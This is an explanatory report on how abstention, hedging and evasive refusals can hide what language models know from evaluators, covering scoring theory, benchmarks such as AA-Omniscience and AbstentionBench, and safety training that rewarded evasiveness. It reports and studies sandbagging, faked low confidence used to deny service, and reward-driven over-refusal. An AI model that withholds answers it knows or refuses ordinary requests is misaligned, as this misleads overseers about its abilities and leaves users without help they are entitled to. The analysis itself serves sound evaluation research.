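# Abstention and hedging as ways for trained models to hide weaknesses from evaluators

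## What abstention and hedging are, and when they are honest

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, leave some questions unanswered. Sometimes they abstain, with a reply such as "I don't know", and sometimes they hedge, qualifying an answer so heavily that nobody could mark it wrong. Evaluators measure what a model can do, usually by scoring its replies to a fixed set of questions called a benchmark. They have to decide how much evidence a non-answer provides. That depends on what caused it, which is rarely clear from the text alone.

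Suppose two models, A and B, both reply "I don't know" to a set of similar questions, and an evaluator then makes them answer. A is right 30% of the time and B 90%. A's replies fairly reflected its chances of being right, but B's did not, and an evaluator who marks both models down as lacking the knowledge is wrong about B. B need not be broken to do this. If its training penalized mistakes more than non-answers, it may simply have learned not to answer. Its replies would then be penalty-driven non-answers, meaning that the model gave them to avoid a penalty when it was not likely to be wrong.

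### The forms a non-answer takes

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines the term very broadly as any refusal to answer. It lists five ways to word a refusal. The model can say that it cannot help, dispute the question, present several perspectives without preferring any, answer cautiously with a disclaimer, or offer nothing concrete because it lacks the knowledge. The survey also includes partial abstention, where a reply first declines to answer and then guesses anyway.

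That broad usage suits a survey, but it groups together cases that an evaluator has to treat differently. This report uses abstention more narrowly, to mean declining to give an answer, typically by saying "I don't know". A refusal is declining for policy or safety reasons. A model that won't explain how to make a nerve agent may or may not know the chemistry, and its refusal is not much evidence either way. Hedging means answering with so many caveats, alternatives or vague phrases that a grader can hardly mark the answer wrong. A summary of perspectives describes what different camps believe without taking a side.

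Any of these can be honest. Wen and colleagues say a model should abstain when the question has no available answer (because it is ambiguous, for example, or nobody could know), when the model's confidence is too low, or when answering would violate human values such as safety or privacy. A model that abstains because a question has no available answer isn't withholding anything.

Whether a hedge is honest depends on what the model knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong; the true date is in autumn. "Some time in autumn" would have been vague but correct, and the right answer from a model that had learned the season but not the day. From a model that could have given the day, the same phrase would be an evasion.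 Whether a model should reply with a summary of perspectives depends on the question. Such a summary is reasonable when the question is whether a state may ever execute murderers, but not when it is whether a particular state executed anybody last year.

Evaluators should not assume by default that abstention is suspect, since many models answer when they should abstain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how individual training examples shape abstention, reports that current models are still poor at abstaining across many kinds of unanswerable question.

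### Coverage, accuracy and the trade between them

The theory of when a machine should decline to answer is decades older than language models. It grew out of machines for reading printed characters, which could set a smudged character aside for a human to inspect. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best policy for such a machine. The machine calculates the probability of each candidate character given the scan. If the most probable candidate has a probability of at least 1 − t, the machine names it; otherwise it rejects the scan. The value of t depends on how harmful errors and rejections are. If the probabilities are correct, this policy rejects the fewest scans of any policy with the same error rate.

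One of Chow's own examples shows how rejection gives up correct answers as well as errors. Patterns come equally often from two classes, and the machine classifies each one from a single measurement. The measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one class and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the other, so only values between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous. In that range the narrower class is twice as likely. A machine that has to answer will therefore choose it and be wrong a third of the time, or on 1/8 of all patterns. A machine that rejects every ambiguous pattern makes no errors, but it rejects 3/8 of all patterns and gives up two correct answers for each error it avoids. Finding some correct answers behind a model's abstentions is therefore not enough to show that anything is wrong, and an evaluator has to consider how often the model would have been right. Model A would have been right 30% of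 the time, and its abstentions were still sensible.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) set out the terms that most later work uses. They split a classifier into two functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to release it. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the classifier releases an answer, and risk is the average loss over the released answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then one minus the risk is the selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the questions the model answered. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right has a coverage of 60%, a selective accuracy of 90% and a plain accuracy, over all the questions, of 54%.

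Coverage and selective accuracy mean little without each other. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a machine can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting everything. They also prove that for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, there are distributions of data on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every input. Reaching very low risk can therefore require a model to reject many inputs, even if it abstains no more than necessary. The usual advice is to plot risk against coverage over the whole range and judge the model by the curve. *SelectiveNet* (2019), a paper on neural networks with a built-in option to reject, follows this advice.

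### When answering beats abstaining

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and takes away L points for a wrong one. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect, if it answers,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. Chow's t is the cost of a rejection minus that of a correct answer, divided by the cost of an error minus that of a correct answer. Here the cost is −1 for a correct answer (a gain is a negative cost), 0 for a rejection and L for an error, so t is 1/(1 + L). The probability needed for an answer, 1 − t, is therefore L/(1 + L).

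| Penalty L | Answering threshold | A's expected score if it answers (30% right) | B's expected score if it answers (90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | 0 |

(Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. That is a slip, since the paper's own formula gives 3.)

Abstaining scores zero in every row. With no penalty, even A scores better on average by guessing, which is why plain accuracy rewards guessing. With any of the three penalties, A should abstain. B should answer at a penalty of 1 or 3, and at 9 answering and abstaining score the same on average. Whether B's "I don't know" is evasive therefore depends on the penalty that suits the question. A penalty of 9 would be far too high for a pub quiz and perhaps too low for the dose of a dangerous drug.

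Evaluators have traditionally applied penalties only when they add up the marks, without telling the model. This is awkward because a model that isn't told the scoring scheme can go only by the stakes its training built in, which may not be the evaluator's. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the scoring scheme in the question itself. It also shows that a penalty for errors creates the same incentives as partial credit for abstaining. For instance, if a correct answer earns 1 point, deducting 3 points for an error creates the same incentive to abstain as awarding 75% of the marks for a blank.

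### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A threshold is useful only to a model that can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls calibration a natural requirement for anything that predicts with probabilities. It also notes that the later stages of training, which reduce false statements, tend to reduce calibration too.

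Calibration does not guarantee good abstention, though. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to skip. To choose well, the model has to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, proves that the common fix for bad calibration, rescaling all confidences while keeping their order, cannot correct errors in the ranking.

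A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a rule as proper if forecasters who report what they believe can expect a penalty no higher than they would for any other report, and as strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives it an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the rule would not be proper, because the model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. *Trustworthy Machine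 Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes how trainers can use a strictly proper rule to make a model's stated confidence match its chance of being right.

### How a score becomes a habit

Training can make a model behave as if it had done the algebra above, even if it never does. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies to a question, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. With a penalty of 1, on questions where the model is right 30% of the time, its attempts average −0.4 and "I don't know" gets 0, so "I don't know" becomes more likely. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it can't take into account what the model could have answered. A grader that gives vague replies a zero encourages vagueness in the same way. Because the same weights produce the replies to every question,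 the habit can also spread to questions that the model would have got right. Further training can undo that, but only while the model still attempts enough of those questions to produce right answers that can be rewarded.

Wen and colleagues describe a reward function, designed by Kang and colleagues in 2024, that ranks abstention above an incorrect answer. OpenAI's published guidance for its models also ranks a correct answer first, abstention second and an incorrect answer last. This ranking is sensible, but it doesn't specify how far apart the three outcomes should be, which determines the confidence threshold for answering. Models can also learn to abstain without reinforcement learning. Some researchers have replaced a model's wrong or uncertain replies with "I don't know" and trained it further on the result. This teaches abstention, but Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which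 training on examples made models too conservative, so that they wrongly declined more questions. Scores also influence models outside training itself because, as Kalai and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper, developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms.

### Two ways to misinform an evaluator

Suppose A and B each take a test of 100 questions. Each answers 60, gets 54 of those right and replies "I don't know" to the other 40. Both have an accuracy of 54%, coverage of 60% and selective accuracy of 90%. If the percentages from the start of this section hold for the 40 unanswered questions, making both answer them would give A 12 more correct answers and B 36 more, for totals of 66 and 90.

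B abstains when it doesn't need to, which is called over-abstention, and this hides what it can do. The harm depends on what the evaluator wanted to find out. Someone choosing a model for a help desk may pass over the better one. Someone checking whether a model has the skills to break into computer networks may wrongly conclude that it doesn't, which is much worse.

A's abstentions were honest, and justified at any penalty of 1 or more, but they can still mislead. If a developer advertises that A is "90% accurate when it answers" and leaves out the coverage, that summary is dishonest because it hides the 40 questions A skipped and the 28 errors it would have made on them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states formally that predictions on rejected inputs do not count towards the selective risk, so they can be arbitrary. If all 40 skipped questions were on tax law,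 the published figure would not reflect A's weakness in tax law at all.

Publishing the coverage largely corrects the report on A, because readers can then see how much A skipped. It doesn't correct the report on B, whose coverage is the same as A's. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs something like a forced-answer test, which makes a model answer the questions it abstained on.

Neither kind of concealment requires anyone, including the model, to intend it. Over-abstention may result simply from a badly set penalty, but people can also cause it deliberately. Rabanser's thesis shows that the operator of a classifier can train it to report low confidence for a chosen group of people or region of inputs, and so deny them service under the pretense of uncertainty, while its overall performance stays high. As a defence, the thesis proposes that an auditor check the system's calibration,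 because this manipulation leaves confidence far below actual accuracy. We would expect the same pattern from B if it stated confidence low enough to match its abstentions. Such an audit can therefore show that the uncertainty is false, but not whether an operator ordered it or a reward produced it by accident.

A model might also withhold answers strategically, because it has recognised a test and a low score would serve some aim of its own. This is a stronger claim than either of the other explanations. Researchers usually call this sandbagging, though some also use the word for underperformance that developers arrange. A low score from a model that knows the right answers is not enough to show strategic withholding, because scoring that treats blanks too favourably can produce the same result. An evaluator would also want to see the withholding appear when there are signs of a test and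 disappear when there are none, while the questions and the stated penalty stay the same.

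## Benchmarks that can be topped by declining to answer

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, was an early benchmark on which a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by declining to answer every question. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, play on common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. The benchmark therefore also measures informativeness, meaning whether a reply at least partly answers the question. The best version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human who took the test scored 94% and 87%.

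In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a paper calling for changes to benchmarks, Ravikumar (2026) notes that TruthfulQA credits truthful non-answers without counting them as a separate outcome. Readers who look at the truthfulness score but not at a second score therefore can't tell how much of it came from non-answers.

Most benchmarks have the opposite fault. They give nothing for declining, which makes guessing the better policy.

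### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations, which are confident falsehoods, to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns it can learn, but others, such as birthdays, are arbitrary. They prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very badly, so pretraining doesn't produce one.

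Later training is supposed to remove such errors, and many techniques do reduce them. According to the second half of the argument, they persist because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Errors carry no penalty, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. As Ravikumar points out, even a random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns a quarter of a point on average.

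Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, abstained often and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked o4-mini, which guessed instead of abstaining.

The 2025 paper surveyed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies from 1 to 10, and its marking guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the nine also use a language model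 to check answers, and these models sometimes accept a bluff.

The paper concludes that adding more tests for hallucination will not be enough, because a developer whose model learns to abstain may see its score rise on one specialist test and fall on most others.

This establishes an incentive to guess, but not how much of models' guessing comes from it. OpenAI concedes in its plain-language summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations affect guessing only if developers train or select models to do well on them.

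### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the scoring scheme in each question. The added text might be an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident. Human exams have long stated their penalties in advance. Examples are India's engineering entrance exam, which deducts marks for errors, and the American SAT, which once did.

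Stating the penalty for wrong answers also makes comparisons fairer. If a test doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model will win when it is high and a bold one when it is low, and neither result shows which model judges its own knowledge better. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every setting by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls this behavioral calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across several penalties, without asking for its confidence.

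In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers a SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer watching accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring, all four models scored better with the method than without it, at every penalty tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). The result at a penalty of 0 is weaker support, because there the researchers had the method pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

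A model can top a benchmark by always abstaining even when the benchmark states a penalty for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them with a score of zero. At a penalty of 0, it would have come last, because the others would have earned points for their right answers. Testing both with and without a penalty can therefore expose a model that always abstains.

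### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

If scoring that ignores abstention encourages guessing, training on such scores should make models abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without giving her weight. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer.

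The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average where abstention was right. This average covers only two pairs, both now old, but the decline appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. To make unanswerable questions in those subjects, the researchers deleted necessary information from standard problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer.

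Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat in one mathematics dataset and fell in another. Its chains of thought often expressed doubts that the final answers left out. An evaluator who sees only the final answer may therefore miss the model's uncertainty, or its knowledge if it answers "I don't know."

Tülu 3 is a family of models released with a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can compare abstention across stages. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between replies. It got worse after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite, checkable answers are responsible. That fits the argument about incentives, but rewards cannot be the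 whole explanation, since abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the example replies included few such questions.

A model that always abstains would also top AbstentionBench on its main metric, scoring 100% on recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. AbstentionBench also measures precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. In three of the mathematics and science datasets, every question with deleted information has an intact original, so a model that always abstains would have a precision of only 50% there. AbstentionBench focuses on recall because the models tested generally had high precision. That was reasonable for those models, but focusing on recall would be misleading if a developer started training for it.

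Recall can also reward hedging, because the benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or includes caveats. A small language model classifies the replies, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a non-answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) combines a penalty for errors with a separate measure of hallucination. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched the benchmark in November 2025. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. They aren't told the size of the penalty, so the benchmark only partly follows Kalai and colleagues'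 proposal.

Another language model then sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The grader should also mark a question as not attempted when the model hedges, for example by saying that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is the right answer. Such a hedge neither gains nor loses points, the same as declining to answer.

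Let c be the number of correct replies, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. The benchmark reports three main figures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index uses the familiar scheme of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those on which it abstained.

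A model that declines all 6,000 questions has c, p and i equal to 0 and a equal to 6,000. Its index is therefore 100 × 0/6,000 = 0, and its hallucination rate is 0/6,000 = 0%, the lowest possible. The index runs from −100 to 100, but in November 2025 only three of the 36 models tested scored above 0. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

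Suppose another model gets 5,999 questions right and one wrong. Its index is almost 100, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered the only question it missed instead of abstaining.

Models A and B from the previous section show the same effect with less extreme numbers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
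| A or B, free to abstain | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54% | 48 | 13% |
| A, made to answer | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66% | 32 | 100% |
| B, made to answer | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 80 | 100% |

For a penalty of 1, the index correctly rewards A for abstaining and B for answering. Both models can lower their hallucination rate by abstaining, so that metric ranks the model that never answers first. A developer who trained B to lower its hallucination rate would teach it to abstain too often.

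The most cautious of the 36 models still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Even so, differences in caution changed the ranking. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which Artificial Analysis (2025) reported as the lowest at launch. These figures imply that GPT-5 got about 49% of the questions wrong and Haiku about 22%. Haiku therefore had the higher index, roughly −6 compared with −10 for GPT-5, despite getting less than half as many questions right.

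Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for an error. With the same replies, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku about 5, reversing their order. A model that declined every question would still score 0, but fewer models would score below it. The better penalty depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person using the model, which can't be determined from the questions.

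### The one-billion-parameter model with the lowest rate

In 2026, one model came close to answering no questions at all. MiniCPM5-1B has one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In August it had the lowest hallucination rate on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest index score, 43, and the highest accuracy, 65%.

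MiniCPM5-1B's own index was −1, and it declined the vast majority of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' release note *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). It would have scored slightly higher by declining all of them. Its hallucination rate of 1% means that it got about 1% of the questions wrong, and its index of −1 means that its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by about 1% of the questions, so it got almost none right. Allowing for rounding, its accuracy was below 1%, or fewer than 60 questions out of 6,000, if both figures come from the same run.

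MiniCPM5-1B was probably not hiding much knowledge. Other models with fewer than two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. A model at −70 cannot have got more than 15% of the questions right, since its right and wrong answers together cannot exceed 100%. If MiniCPM5-1B knew about as much as these models, its chance of being right was usually far below 50%, the point above which answering raises the expected score. Artificial Analysis called its abstention "the more honest posture", which seems fair on these figures. A test that forced it to answer every question would settle whether it was hiding knowledge.

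The abstentions may have been honest, but the ranking still misled at least one user. On the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the user asked how it could be beating the leading models and called it almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. According to the reply on OpenBMB's page, a small model can avoid hallucinations by often refusing to answer, so the figure should be read together with accuracy and the answer rate. The lab had not advertised the result for this reason.

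Its larger successor, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted more questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 29% of them and got 8% right, for a hallucination rate of 22% and an index of −12. Only about 28% of its attempts were correct, so it answered many questions it should have skipped. It still scored far above Qwen3.5 9B, which got 16% of the questions right but had an index of −53 because it guessed much more.

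### Version 1.1 and the current leaders

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 it had published, corrected some of the rest, and added new ones. Scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version, and most models score lower. The index is now called the net score, but abstentions still count as 0.

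Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 on its maximum setting with both the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. A model that declined every question would no longer rank near the top by net score. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, is third at 8%.

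The hallucination rate reveals little by itself. Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, and got 79% of the questions right, so it must have got about 12% wrong. Those errors make up roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right, and that share is its hallucination rate. It is many times higher than the rate for LFM3-1.7B.

The hallucination rate also affects a more prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into an overall score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would get nothing for accuracy but the full 5 points for not hallucinating. Fable 5.2 gets about 2 points for that component and nearly 8 for accuracy. Five points hardly matter at the top of the ranking, but they do among small models such as Inkling 2 Mini,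 which was released in November 2026 and scored 20 in total.

### Which figures silence can improve

A model can get the best possible hallucination rate by declining to answer every question. Its index score would then be 0. This raises the score of a model that would otherwise be wrong more often than right, and lowers it for one that would be right more often. Declining to answer can lower accuracy but never raise it, which is misleading when evaluators would find a low score reassuring.

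Reporting the index alongside the hallucination rate does not solve the problem. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index and have a hallucination rate of 0%. It would have beaten Claude 4.5 Haiku on both figures in November 2025, even though Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly. The hallucination rate has to be paired with accuracy, which would be zero for the silent model. Readers can also work out the other outcomes from these two figures. For example, MiniCPM5-2B answered 8% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 22% applies to the other 92%, so it got about 20% of all the questions wrong and declined or only partially answered about 72%.

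Accuracy and coverage would work just as well and are easier to understand. Ravikumar asks benchmark maintainers to publish every model's abstention rate, which would supply the coverage, but telling A from B would still require a forced-answer test.

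## How safety training came to reward evasive answers

A model that declines every question gets a perfect truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, and its replies are also harmless. If developers score replies for harmlessness and train a model on those scores, the model may learn to say very little, as happened at Anthropic in 2022.

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. A later version still avoided some harmless questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters.

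Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also reported in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) that the assistant often refused controversial questions, and that one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of a conversation. They traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasion when judging the assistant's replies.

### How comparisons become a reward

The crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked one. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming) and chose the more harmful reply, and the researchers then treated the other reply as the better one. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

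Next, the researchers trained a second language model, the preference model, to predict these judgements. It gives each reply a score r, and the scores of two replies, A and B, imply how likely a rater is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Only the difference in scores matters. If raters prefer A nine times out of ten, A should score about 2.2 higher, and if they are evenly split, the scores should be equal. In the last step, the score served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

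Suppose a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, and the assistant can provide a plan, say "I can't answer that", or thoughtfully explain why the robbery is a bad idea. If raters find the plan more harmful than the refusal in 90% of comparisons, the refusal scores 2.2 higher than the plan. The explanation can at best tie with the refusal, unless raters give credit for talking the user out of the crime. If a clumsy phrase makes the explanation seem more harmful than the refusal in 60% of comparisons, it scores 0.4 lower than the refusal. The percentages are invented, but the example illustrates why a rater who looks only for harm has little reason to reward content.

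The bare refusal is also easier to learn because, as Bai and colleagues pointed out in April, the model only has to recognise harmful requests. On red-teaming prompts, their assistant scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, but its helpfulness scores were ordinary. They concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they expected such an assistant to be very difficult to red-team. Evaluators would see few failures and learn little about what the model might do if a prompt got past the refusal.

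Asking workers for the more harmful reply probably made the evasiveness worse. Each conversation continued from the reply they chose, so after the first turn the data contained little about how to handle a harmful request well. The researchers wanted the model to act as what they called a "hostage negotiator", explaining the harm and perhaps changing the user's mind. The December paper attributes more of the problem to asking workers simply to judge harmlessness, and mentions the request for the more harmful reply as another possible cause. Both explanations are the researchers' suspicions, not experimental results.

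The preference model rewarded non-answers only on some prompts. On a test question about how US presidential elections work, it strongly favoured a polished answer with the wrong number of electors over "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer." Its other confident mistakes on that test were of the same kind. The same reward could therefore encourage a model to evade prompts that looked harmful and bluff on the rest.

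### Harmless but not evasive

In the April paper, the researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For the December paper, they stopped using human judgements of harm in training. Instead, they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They told the model to criticise its reply for harmful content and then rewrite it. The rewritten reply called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers then trained a new model on many such rewrites, few of which were evasive.

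In the second stage, this new model wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and another model judged which reply in each pair better fitted one of the principles. These judgements replaced the crowdworkers' harm labels in training the preference model, though people still compared replies for helpfulness. The reinforcement learning step was the same as before.

Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". It still declined unethical requests, but explained why. Crowdworkers rated it significantly more harmless than the assistant trained on human harm labels.

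That second result needs some care because the researchers had changed the test as well as the training, telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This instruction applied only to the tests, and the older assistant had learned from data collected without it. The older assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training, which the researchers attribute to its growing evasiveness. Some of the new assistant's lead therefore reflects the new instruction. On a separate measure, which rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 4, both assistants became less harmful during training. The evidence that the new method reduced evasion is stronger than the evidence that it reduced harm.

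When the researchers trained for too long with the new reward, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Grading the content of the reply

Refusal training remained common after 2022. OpenAI used it to teach o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much this decision could depend on wording. They asked o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic composition from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when the request sounded slightly more suspicious.

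Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades what the reply contains. The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader then gives the reply a safety score s and another a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

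r = h × s

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. The table illustrates this with invented scores for a request that might be innocent or dangerous.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full answer with borderline detail | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
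| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The bare refusal is perfectly safe but gets almost no reward, whereas the 2022 preference model would have scored it highly. Without the credit for indirect help, the borderline answer would get the highest reward in the table, and training would push the model towards riskier replies.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the replies. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe replies were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious. Some of that gain comes from how the scale is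 defined, since a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice or good alternatives gets a higher one.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy gave similar verdicts on requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

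GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its failures were less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method.

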